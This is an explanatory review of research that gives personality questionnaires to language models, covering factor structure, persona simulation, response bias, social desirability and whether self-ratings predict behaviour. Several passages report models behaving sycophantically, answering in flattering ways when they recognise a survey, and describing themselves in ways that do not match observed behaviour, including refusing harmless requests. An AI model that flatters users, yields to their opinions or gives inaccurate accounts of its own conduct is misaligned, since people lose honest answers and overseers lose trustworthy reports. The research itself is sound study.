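But a difference can be statistically significant and still be small. Suppose a researcher runs each of six models 100 times, and differences between the models account for only 3% of the variance in the answers. The usual test statistic, F, compares the variation between models with the variation within them, and its expected value would be about 1 + 100 × 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or 4.1. Anything above about 2.2 is significant at the 5% level, so the researcher would probably find a significant difference.

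Zierahn and colleagues also found that four of the Big Five traits merged into a single factor in the models' answers, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. Two traits correlated at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance, so a model's score on one closely predicts its score on the other. Some psychologists find a general factor in people too, but the five traits normally remain distinguishable.

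This result is harder to dismiss than the 3%. A lack of variety among the models can hide factors that exist, but it doesn't explain why four traits become nearly identical, so something else must be making them vary together.

One possible explanation is the training that turns a model into an assistant. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions. The results suggested that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers want, shifts Big Five scores towards socially desirable traits. If this training shifts four traits at once, they will look like one trait in any sample where some models have had more of it than others.

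But the influence would have to be very strong. Suppose half the models in a sample had received the training and the four traits were otherwise unrelated. To produce correlations of 0.92, the two halves would have to differ by nearly seven standard deviations on each trait, measured by the spread within each half, so a simple split between trained and untrained models is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Response bias could also contribute, since a model that tends to agree will score higher on every trait whose items are mostly forward-keyed. Meyer and colleagues attribute much of models' apparent profiles to measurement artefacts.

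Zierahn and colleagues concluded that Big Five scores don't measure a construct equivalent to human personality in language models. This conclusion is well supported as a claim about differences between models, because the human factors didn't appear even with adapted items and a large, varied sample.

Their March review argued more broadly that models fully meet none of six criteria for a personality trait: that it is internal, stable over time, consistent across situations, different between individuals, relevant to behaviour and useful as a description. The review called the evidence on stability over time insufficient and inconclusive, and the evidence on behaviour mixed. Such findings justify withholding the word "personality", but they don't show that models lack these features.

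### Traits that researchers set in the prompt

The best evidence for humanlike structure comes from studies in which researchers tell a model what kind of person to be. Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues, who carried out the study of 18 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, developed a procedure for giving models personality inventories and checking the reliability and construct validity of the answers. They also used prompts to change trait levels. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), which uses their approach to build simulated social networks, says their result shows that researchers can set a target level of a trait and recover it from the questionnaire "with substantial validity".

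The March review by Zierahn and colleagues includes the study among those in which a personality set by the prompt affected output beyond test answers, in this case social media posts. Mercer, Martin and Swatton, who later ran their own persona study, cite the team's finding that fine-tuning made the personality structure more stable. A prompt that reliably makes a chatbot more outgoing is useful to a company designing a game character or a tutor for nervous students.

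Sühr and colleagues noted that their reliability figures were considerably lower than those Serapio-García's team had found for Google's PaLM models. They suggested that PaLM might be better at simulating people or that the other team's longer questionnaire might be responsible. The BFI-2, which Sühr's team used, has 12 items per trait, while the IPIP-NEO-300 has 60. If GPT-3.5's alpha of 0.70 came from 12 items, adding 48 more with the same average correlation between items would raise it to 0.92, so length alone could account for much of the gap.

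It is also unclear how much a recovered trait reveals about the model. When a prompt describes somebody very outgoing and the model then agrees that it likes parties, the model has understood the description and applied it to the item. Its training text may also have helped. *FATE-5* (2026), which presents a method for controlling Big Five traits, warns that this text may contain widely available questionnaire items, and therefore uses different inventories for training and evaluation. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* adds that a personality that looks right on the questionnaire may not last through a long interaction, because scores change with the wording, the item order and the conversation so far.

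### A population of invented people

The HEXACO model came from studies of the adjectives people use to describe personality. In 2004, Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and Lewis Goldberg analysed how 310 people had rated themselves on 1,710 English adjectives and found six factors. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, repeated the study with 310 personas played by GPT-4. GPT-4 also wrote their biographies, with occupations chosen to match the 2021 census of England and Wales.

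The personas' answers were far from random. In the six-factor solution, three factors were clear and resembled low honesty, low extraversion and low agreeableness, but the other three were poorly defined. None of the six matched conscientiousness or emotionality. The researchers preferred a ten-factor solution, which had the highest average alpha (0.73). It included versions of all six human traits, though it split emotionality into three parts, one of which was mostly about gender, with words such as "womanly" and "gentlemanlike".

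Average alpha is a questionable basis for choosing ten factors. Several of the six-factor alphas were negative, which often happens when a scale includes opposites such as "messy" and "overneat" without reverse-scoring one of them. If that happened here, those factors may have been more coherent than their alphas suggest.

Mercer and colleagues then gave the same personas a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. The absolute correlation between the questionnaire scores and scores on the six matching adjective factors averaged 0.77 and reached 0.93 for conscientiousness. Each persona therefore scored similarly on two quite different tests.

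When other models played the same personas, the average correlation with GPT-4's adjective factors was 0.75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.71 for Phi-4 and only 0.22 for the much smaller Llama 3.2. On honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness, Phi-4 matched GPT-4's factors slightly better than GPT-4's own questionnaire answers did. Mercer and colleagues note that Phi-4 was distilled from GPT-4, so its agreement is not fully independent. But Claude comes from a different company and matched GPT-4's factors about as well overall. The biographies are a more likely source of the agreement, since all the models received them.

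The results depended heavily on the biographies. For a second population, the researchers asked GPT-4 for people with a "profession", and it produced a less varied group that included 20 architects, 20 entrepreneurs and 15 graphic designers. Their flaws were mild, such as poor time management. For 44 adjectives, including "deceitful" and "treacherous", every persona gave the same answer, compared with seven adjectives in the census-based group. The best solution had eight factors and no longer included one for honesty.

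Introversion and a lack of scholarly interests appeared as factors in both populations of characters, so the structure was not only a product of one set of biographies. But the honesty factor disappeared when the characters were nicer, even though GPT-4 was the model both times. If that factor had described GPT-4's own personality, it should have appeared again.

### Simulated people with measured traits

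Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, used numbers from real people instead of descriptions in words to specify what kind of person a model should simulate. They began with 15,775 people who had answered a 50-item IPIP inventory, and used factor analysis to estimate each person's level on the Big Five. They then added a small trainable component to an existing language model, leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. The component converts the five numbers into signals the model can use, and they trained it to predict how each person had answered 30 of the items.

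To create an artificial respondent, the researchers drew five trait levels at random from a distribution with the same averages and correlations as the human data. The model then gave a probability for each answer from 1 to 5, and the software picked an answer at random according to those probabilities. Always choosing the most likely answer would have removed the variation specific to each item, which factor analysis needs.

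Milano and Marocco compared the factors in the artificial and human answers with Tucker's congruence coefficient, the same kind of measure that Gurven and colleagues used with the Tsimane:

congruence = Σ(human loading × simulated loading) / √(Σ human loading² × Σ simulated loading²)

Each sum covers all the items, and the researchers averaged the result over the five traits. They tested with 20 IPIP items left out of training, and then with the BFI-2, which has different items. The table gives the results for the smaller of their two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and for a comparison between two halves of the human sample.

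| Respondents | 20 new IPIP items | BFI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no trait information | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Model with the trait levels described in the prompt | 0.46–0.50 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Small network in place of the language model | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Model with the trained component | 0.84–0.86 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Other half of the human sample | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The trained component made the factors much more humanlike than a description in the prompt did. The language model was also necessary, since a small network given the same trait levels and a numerical summary of each item's text did poorly on new items. Apparently the language model had already learned enough about what the items mean to apply the five traits to items that were not used in training.

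Part of the result came from the method itself, because the trait levels were based on a factor analysis of people's answers to all 50 items, including the 20 used in the test, and the correlations between traits were taken from the human data. The researchers also used the answers to those 20 items to choose which version of the trained component to keep. The BFI-2 results are less open to this objection, but their congruence was slightly below 0.85, the conventional threshold for fair similarity. Even perfect congruence wouldn't establish metric invariance, because halving every simulated loading leaves the coefficient unchanged.

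Milano and Marocco looked for patterns they hadn't built in by giving the artificial respondents scales for grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. In people, grit correlates mainly with conscientiousness. That correlation was 0.54 in the artificial sample and 0.56 in a human sample that had answered the same items. But grit also correlated at 0.37 with openness in the artificial sample, compared with 0.08 in people. The model's answers seemed to link good qualities more strongly than people's answers do.

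This bias makes some of the other results look better than they are. A simple rule that good qualities go with high openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and low neuroticism matched the published human correlations almost as well as the model did (0.82 against 0.87, on average). Milano and Marocco therefore estimated the separate contribution of each trait. In all ten trained versions of the two models, conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit and extraversion the strongest predictor of leadership, which the simple rule can't explain. For procrastination and self-esteem, the expected trait was the strongest predictor in only six and five of the ten versions, respectively.

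### Why the results are compatible

The artificial respondents differed from one another because researchers had supplied them with human trait levels. Their answers can therefore form the Big Five without measuring the model's own personality. Similarly, if a novelist filled in a personality inventory for 300 characters, the answers might form the Big Five, which would show that the novelist understands how people differ but not whether the novelist is outgoing. The 244 models in Zierahn and colleagues' study answered for themselves, and they differed because developers had built and trained them differently. Those differences need not follow the human pattern.

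Both sets of results can therefore be right, even about the same model. A model may reproduce how conscientious people answer a questionnaire and convincingly simulate hundreds of them, while its own answers differ little from those of other assistants. The results would conflict only if studies used the same kind of respondent and found different factors, as some persona studies have. Sühr and colleagues used short descriptions of hobbies and jobs and found no clear five-factor structure. Mercer and colleagues got different factors from two sets of biographies. Milano and Marocco, who supplied the human traits themselves, came closest to the human pattern. In these studies, personas with more information about human differences yielded factors closer to the human ones.

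The factors recovered from personas don't help much in interpreting a chatbot's score, such as a 4.5 on agreeableness. They could support trying out a new questionnaire on artificial respondents before paying people to answer it. Milano and Marocco recommend this as a first screening before studies with people, and advise against using artificial respondents to set norms or make decisions about real individuals.

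## Reversed items: separating traits from response bias

Response bias might help explain why four of the Big Five traits nearly merged in the answers of 244 models. A respondent with this bias favours one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. The best-known form is acquiescence, the tendency to agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimated acquiescence effect of around 10% in surveys of people.

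Meyer and colleagues measured response bias in 56 instruction-tuned models, counting each model as one respondent. Ten were proprietary, and 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered the IPIP-NEO-300, for which the researchers also had answers from 20,993 people. The models also completed 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking that 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study.

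### Pulling trait and bias apart

The method starts from a simple equation for one answer:

answer = midpoint ± (trait − midpoint) + bias + error

The sign is plus for a forward-keyed item and minus for a reverse-keyed one. Over many items the errors roughly cancel, which leaves two averages of the raw answers, before the scorer flips anything:

forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

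More of the trait raises the forward mean and lowers the reverse mean, whereas more bias raises both.

Suppose a model's answers average 4.2 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Half the difference between the means is 0.4, so the trait estimate is 3 + 0.4 = 3.4. The average of the means is 3.8, so the response bias is 3.8 − 3 = +0.8. A tester who used only the forward-keyed items would give the model a neuroticism score of 4.2, well above the midpoint, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would flip 3.4 and get 2.6, slightly below it.

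The same reasoning works for a whole sample. Differences in the trait push respondents' forward and reverse means in opposite directions, and differences in bias push them in the same direction. The covariance of the two means is therefore the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If trait and bias are unrelated, and enough items have averaged out the error, each mean has a variance equal to the sum of the two. Dividing the covariance by that sum gives the correlation between the means:

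ρ = (bias variance − trait variance) / (bias variance + trait variance)

Rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

bias share = bias variance / (bias variance + trait variance) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 would mean that respondents differ only in the trait, and +1 that they differ only in bias.

### Models and people on the same 300 items

For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people, which gives a bias share of (1 − 0.82) / 2, or 9%. In models it was +0.68, which gives (1 + 0.68) / 2, or 84%. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% between models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Without them, the correlations were lower but still positive for every trait, ranging from +0.55 to +0.74.

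Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the bias was not simply a tendency to agree. Meyer and colleagues also checked whether the models had just misinterpreted negatives such as "not", which are common in reverse-keyed items. Leaving out the items with negatives hardly changed the correlations.

These percentages describe differences between respondents. They don't mean that 84% of a model's neuroticism score is bias, because most of the bias cancels when a scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers and averages all the items. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so (33 − 27) / 60, or a tenth, of the bias remains in the average. The model with a bias of +0.8 would score 0.08 points too high. On a questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items, such as the Machiavellianism part of the Short Dark Triad, it would score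 0.8 points too high.

The claim in the paper's title, that models' apparent profiles are "largely a measurement artifact", therefore fits one-sided questionnaires better than total scores on the IPIP-NEO-300. A balanced inventory cancels the bias, but little variation between models then remains.

More capable models had less bias, but the improvement was uneven. Among the open models, bias fell only slightly with size, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also found no consistent trend across three sizes of Llama 2. The ten proprietary models, which Meyer and colleagues tested in April and May 2026, were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched that of individual people on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

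On an index that covers both personality and risk, the average bias was 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones. The paper compares these figures with a human value of 0.09, which understates how biased individual people are because it comes from averaging many people's answers, so those who lean high cancel out those who lean low.

Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that ten proprietary models are too few for firm conclusions. They tested every model at temperature zero without a persona. Because they included no base models, they can't say whether assistant training creates the bias. Their equation also doesn't account for other response habits, such as choosing extreme answers or staying near the middle.

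### Why a high alpha can mislead

Response bias can make items correlate, and so raise Cronbach's alpha, even when no trait is involved. For example, models might answer ten items purely from bias, with a correlation of 0.6 between the raw answers to any two items. After the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers, a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item correlate at −0.6. The table shows how this affects alpha.

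| Reverse-keyed items | Average correlation after flipping | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 5 of 10 | −0.07 | −1.67 |

A trait of the same strength would give an alpha of 0.94 in every row. When all the items point the same way, a trait can't be distinguished from response bias, and a couple of reverse-keyed items may not be enough to expose the bias.

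The models' answers followed this pattern closely. Across the 29 scales and tasks (five for personality and 24 for risk), the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. Scales with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, while on balanced scales consistency fell to about zero and alpha turned negative. Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten prompting conditions, varying whether the models could see earlier items and whether the answer options came in the usual order, and the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95.

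The correlation in people was −0.41. Human answers also become somewhat less consistent as a scale includes more reverse-keyed items, perhaps because people misread some of them, but their consistency remains well above zero on balanced scales.

A researcher can therefore make models look more consistent by dropping the reverse-keyed items. When Contreras gave 25 models the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the extraversion scale had an alpha of 0.17 with all its items and 0.93 with only the forward-keyed ones. He used the forward-keyed version in his later analyses. The higher alpha is a poor reason to trust that version, since response bias alone could have produced the increase.

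But bias alone doesn't explain his other results. The remaining four traits had alphas of 0.63 to 0.80 with the reverse-keyed items included. Four of the nine conscientiousness items are reverse-keyed, so pure bias would have made the average correlation among the nine slightly negative. The trait's alpha of 0.72 implies an average of about 0.22. Many of his models were larger than the open ones in the study by Meyer and colleagues, which may be part of the reason.

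Apart from response bias, models may answer related items alike because they recognise which ones belong together. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* looked for the same consistency without self-ratings, using the probabilities that models gave to different replies. The probabilities of replies that expressed the same trait or value varied almost as much as those of randomly grouped replies. Human ratings of the same replies did show the expected groups, so the replies themselves don't explain the result.

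Stable scores aren't good evidence of a trait either. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 questionnaires in Russian to 22 models and reported "coherent and relatively stable psychological patterns". Scores on the BFI-2 were very stable across repeated runs and temperature settings. But a model that gave the same number to every item would also get the same score each time. Meyer and colleagues found that models' response biases are stable too, especially within one questionnaire.

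### Choices between gambles

Response bias can also affect tests that record choices instead of self-descriptions. In a typical risk task, the respondent picks between two gambles labelled A and B. If B is always the riskier one, a model that tends to answer B will appear risk-seeking. As with questionnaires, the solution is to vary the order, so that the riskier gamble is A in some problems and B in others.

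When the tasks were balanced in this way, the models' choices were no more consistent than their answers to balanced questionnaires, and on one task alpha was −0.52. This evidence is more limited than the questionnaire evidence because only three of the 24 risk measures in the main comparison were such tasks. In one of the three, the position of the riskier gamble also depended on whether the problem involved gains or losses. Many people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. A model that did the same would look inconsistent on that task even if it ignored the letters.

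### Social desirability is a different problem

A respondent who wants to look good agrees with flattering items and disagrees with unflattering ones. Suppose a model answers 2 to "I worry about things" and 4 to "I keep my cool". The trait estimate is 3 + (2 − 4) / 2 = 2, and the bias is (2 + 4) / 2 − 3 = 0. A respondent who is calm and one who only wants to seem calm would both get these scores, even with reverse-keyed items, so some of what Meyer and colleagues count as trait may be social desirability.

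Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave the first large demonstration of this effect in models in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models in batches of different sizes, with a new conversation for each batch. When GPT-4 received 20 items at once instead of one, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its scores on the other four traits rose. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could recognize a personality survey from five random items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items together.

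Salecha and colleagues also wrote two new versions of the questionnaire, one with every item forward-keyed and one with every item reverse-keyed. The average shift was 0.76 points in the first version and 0.37 in the second. If GPT-4 had only become more inclined to agree, the shift would have changed direction in the reverse-keyed version. Averaging the two shifts cancels any change in agreement and leaves about 0.57 points. Most of the shift was therefore towards desirable answers, as long as the rewritten items meant the same as the originals.

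This result helps reconcile studies that seem to disagree about models' profiles. Meyer and colleagues presented each item separately in their main analysis, and the models they tested clustered near the middle of every trait. GPT-4 had also scored fairly close to the middle when given one item at a time.

Newer models still tend to give flattering answers, though not on every trait. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 in a human sample. Its extraversion score of 3.10 was close to the human sample's 3.18.

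*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) extended the comparison to anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. Four models from 2024 were told to answer as "a random member of the public" and were given either one item at a time or the whole questionnaire at once. Showing the whole questionnaire led to healthier answers in 14 of 16 comparisons. For example, GPT-4o mini's average depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27.

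Social desirability is only one possible reason for the shifts. O'Malley notes that a longer prompt might also change the tone of the answers or pull them towards the middle of the scale. All 14 shifts brought the models closer to the published averages for people, so a model that recognised the questionnaire may instead have imitated an ordinary member of the public more accurately.

Researchers can reduce socially desirable responding by making respondents choose between equally flattering statements. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, paired statements about different traits that had nearly the same desirability rating. They compared this format with ordinary agreement ratings, using nine models that played 50 invented people. Telling the models to make a good impression significantly shifted all 45 scores (five traits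 for each of nine models) with ordinary ratings, but only four with matched pairs.

Despite the improvement, scores from the matched pairs usually followed the characters' intended personalities less closely. This may be partly because the test was shorter, with 30 judgements instead of 60. The study also shows how a model responds when told to impress, which may differ from how it responds without that instruction.

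### Refusals and languages

A refusal has no position on the scale, so it is missing data rather than response bias. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 777 questionnaire items and got valid answers to 70.12% of them on average. A short instruction to answer as a person taking a psychological test raised this to 90.40%. The instruction also changed scores slightly. Increases averaged 3.3% of the maximum score, and decreases averaged 2.1%.

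Refusals and response bias may still be connected. The open models that Meyer and colleagues tested could give only valid answers, so a model that would otherwise have responded that the item doesn't apply had to pick a number, and might have based it on the format. The published results don't show how often this happened, but comparing bias on items that models usually refuse with bias on items they usually answer would help.

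Xie and colleagues also gave the questionnaires in eight languages. In 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in at least one language differed from the English scores by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a scale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. The researchers attribute such differences to the cultures behind the training text, which is plausible for this example. But software translated the items and people checked only a sample, so some items may have changed meaning. A model might also give higher numbers in one language than in another whatever the item says, and on a one-sided scale that would look like a cultural difference. Calculating the bias separately for each language would show whether this happens.

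### Whether the items mean anything to a model

A language model can't go to parties, so it has no experience to draw on when it rates "I like to go to parties". If an item doesn't apply to the model, it may have little besides the answer format to base its rating on, so we would expect a large response bias. Meyer and colleagues accept that their results could reflect unsuitable instruments, a lack of stable dispositions in models, or both.

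Some evidence suggests that the items are at fault. Among the Big Five, models showed the most bias on extraversion and the least on agreeableness, a trait that makes more sense as a description of a chatbot, though the difference could be due to chance. Contreras wrote items for language models, on habits such as adding unrequested background, and reverse-keyed about half of them. On his final scales, the forward- and reverse-keyed items differed by no more than 0.22 points on average, and alphas were at least 0.93. However, he had kept only the 100 best-fitting items out of 240, and two of his five scales had so few items keyed in the opposite direction from the rest that he advises treating them as one-sided.

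Other findings are harder to explain this way. Questions about worry seem no more applicable to a model than questions about parties, yet neuroticism had the highest alpha of any full scale when Contreras used the human inventory. The models were also inconsistent when choosing between two written gambles, a task that requires no body or social life.

Models do differ in ways that response bias can't explain. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had models rate words on qualities such as how pleasant or moral they are. They separated each model's general tendency to rate high or low from its reactions to particular words. Those reactions accounted for 4.8% to 34.0% of the variation, depending on the quality. A model can therefore have stable reactions of its own that a personality inventory doesn't capture.

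If human items are meaningless to models, the results are weak evidence about whether models have dispositions. The inventory scores would still be no use as measures of human traits, since a respondent can't report its extraversion by answering questions that don't apply to it. One solution is to rewrite the items. Meyer and colleagues suggest another that takes less work but hasn't been tested: keep the wording and reverse the order of the answer options for half the items. That could separate a preference for one end of the scale from the content of the answers, but questions about parties, for example, still wouldn't apply to a model.

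## Questionnaire scores compared with what models do

Answers free of response bias can still predict a respondent's behaviour poorly. Someone may sincerely believe they are patient and yet lose their temper every morning. Psychologists therefore look for evidence that scores predict behaviour outside the test, which they call criterion evidence. Researchers can look for the same evidence in models without first deciding whether models have personalities.

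### How well people's answers predict their behaviour

Personality questionnaires predict what people do, but only modestly. Psychologists argued for decades about whether traits or situations matter more. *Why Most Psychologists Should Assess and Report Personality* (Pinon, 2019) reports that many researchers now accept that both have important effects. In 2022, Ethan Zell and Tara Lesick combined 54 meta-analyses and found that conscientiousness correlated at 0.19 with performance at work, in education and elsewhere. The correlations for the other four traits were between 0.10 and 0.13 in size.

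*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) also cites about 0.20 as the usual upper limit for correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours. If both are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.20 means that 56% of people who score above average on the trait are also above average on the behaviour, compared with 50% by chance. Intending to do a specific thing correlates more strongly with doing it, at about 0.47, and the equivalent figure is 66%.

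Researchers can also compare self-ratings with observers' ratings. *Unravelling Work Drive* cites a meta-analysis by Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones, which found that observers' ratings of personality are reliable and accurate. Observers are less likely to agree with self-ratings after only a brief meeting. In *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews*, observers rated 55 people on six traits after a short structured interview. Their ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.41 for extraversion and 0.33 for agreeableness, but the other four correlations were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

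A single act depends on much besides personality, so personality scores predict the average of many acts better than they predict one. Suppose extraversion correlates at 0.2 with how much people talk on any one occasion, and the amount they talk on one occasion correlates at 0.1 with the amount they talk on another. Extraversion would then correlate at about 0.53 with the average over 20 occasions. A study that averages many samples of a model's behaviour should likewise find stronger correlations than one that records a single choice.

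### Big Five scores and laboratory tasks

*The Personality Illusion* gave models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. It first compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their scores varied significantly less between runs on every trait except agreeableness. Their self-regulation scores also rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as people's do.

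The paper's description of the tuned models as roughly 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness is based on a misreading of a regression coefficient. The coefficient, 1.48, comes from a logistic regression that used the trait scores to predict whether a model was tuned. With the other traits held constant, each extra standard deviation of openness multiplied the odds that a model was tuned by e^1.48, or about 4.4. The direction of the difference is clear, but the coefficient doesn't give its size in standard deviations.

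The researchers then gave four tasks to the six tuned models and six larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

- In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad cards lost them. Turning over more cards meant taking more risk.
- In a word-association task, the model matched names from two social groups with good and bad words, which gave a measure of stereotyping.
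- In a confidence task, the model answered factual questions, half of which contained invented names, and rated its confidence twice. The researchers scored how well its confidence matched its accuracy and whether the two ratings agreed.
- In a sycophancy task, the model judged a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

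About 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and only 52% of those were in the direction that human research would predict, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did somewhat better. Among all associations, significant or not, 64% were in the predicted direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only the last was clearly above chance. Even if all 12 models were at chance, the probability that at least one would produce a result at least as strong as Qwen3's would be about one in four.

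The design could also have missed real dispositions, just as factor analysis of repeated runs can miss a stable trait. The main comparison analysed each model separately, so a model that always called itself agreeable and always gave in to users would show no correlation. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether models that rate themselves as more agreeable are also more sycophantic.

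The persona experiment avoids this problem because the researchers deliberately changed the self-descriptions. They used three ways of telling a model to be agreeable, then ran regressions to predict whether a model had the persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had the persona by at least 37, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by at most 1.4. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise raised self-rated self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking in the card game.

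An agreeable person needn't change their mind about a moral dilemma, so part of this gap may reflect the choice of task. Prompted personalities affect some behaviour, such as the social media posts in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues. Persona prompts may change how a model writes more easily than what it decides.

### A questionnaire written for models

The Big Five may be the wrong traits for models. Contreras tested this explanation by writing 300 items about things models are known to do, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, including "I state things plainly without qualifying language". The other 60 each described a user's request and offered four possible responses. If models' answers to these items also failed to predict their behaviour, the use of human traits couldn't be the whole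 explanation.

Contreras gave every item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers and found five factors in the ratings of the statements: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The same factors appeared in the first 15 runs and the last 15, with congruence of at least 0.957. Both halves came from the same models, so this shows that the models' answers were stable but doesn't show that another 25 models would produce the same factors. When he left out each developer in turn, at least 90 of the 100 retained items stayed on their original factor, but the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models (congruence 0.61). The five-factor model also fit the data poorly overall (CFI 0.646).

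To observe behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five responses to each from every model, 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on the same five qualities. Three AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each scored every response except those from its own company's models. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | What a high score describes | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
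|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
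| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves matched neither group's ratings well. The correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings was 0.09, so when a model rates itself above average on a quality, there is only about a 53% chance that people also rate it above average. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded than average.

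Verbosity was the partial exception, because people's ratings matched the models' self-reports better than response length did. Models that called themselves verbose didn't write noticeably longer responses, and the correlation with word count was only 0.12. This may be because the verbosity items are mostly about disclaimers and unrequested extras.

Response bias probably does not explain the overall result, since forward- and reverse-keyed items on the final scales had similar averages. Contreras suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves as good assistants without making their behaviour match. The rating format may also contribute to the result. The models' rankings on the statements were unrelated to their rankings on the 60 scenarios covering the same subjects (average correlation −0.07), so a model's self-ratings did not predict even which response it would choose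 in a hypothetical case.

### When AI judges agree with the self-report

On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated much more strongly with the AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's ratings (0.18). A developer who checked this scale only against AI judges would have concluded that it worked quite well. The correlation with the judges rose to 0.67 after Contreras adjusted for word count, formatting and exclamation marks, so length and formatting don't explain the agreement. The models and the judges may agree because they have learned a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

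The difference may be smaller than it looks. People rated far fewer responses than the AI judges did, so their average ratings are noisier. Contreras estimated the reliability of people's responsiveness ratings at 0.47. If people and judges were measuring the same quality and only people's ratings were noisy, we would expect self-reports to correlate with people's ratings at about 0.53 × √0.47 = 0.36. The observed correlation of 0.18 is half that, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.46. The difference between the correlations with judges' and people's ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but only without correcting for testing five factors. This result is a good reason to check AI judges against people, but weak evidence of a bias that models and judges share.

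### How much the weak correlations prove

Unreliable ratings could hide a real relationship. The highest correlation researchers can expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Contreras estimated the reliability of people's ratings by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings in half and comparing the halves. Reliability ranged from 0.31 for deference and verbosity to 0.62 for guardedness, so the highest correlations to expect were between 0.55 and 0.78. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation for verbosity from 0.40 to 0.71 but leaves the other four between −0.18 and 0.26, so noise in the ratings can't account for most of the weak results.

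The small number of models is a more serious limitation. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, and the interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70. In people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour usually reaches 0.20 at most, and an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size would require about 190 independent models. So the study is too small to show whether any one factor fails to predict behaviour in models or predicts it as weakly as in people.

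The average correlation across the five factors is more precise, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The interval rules out a moderate average correlation, though its upper end is close to the human figure for single behaviours. But Contreras averaged ratings over many responses, and his items described the same qualities that people rated. Both should have made his task easier than predicting a single choice from a Big Five score.

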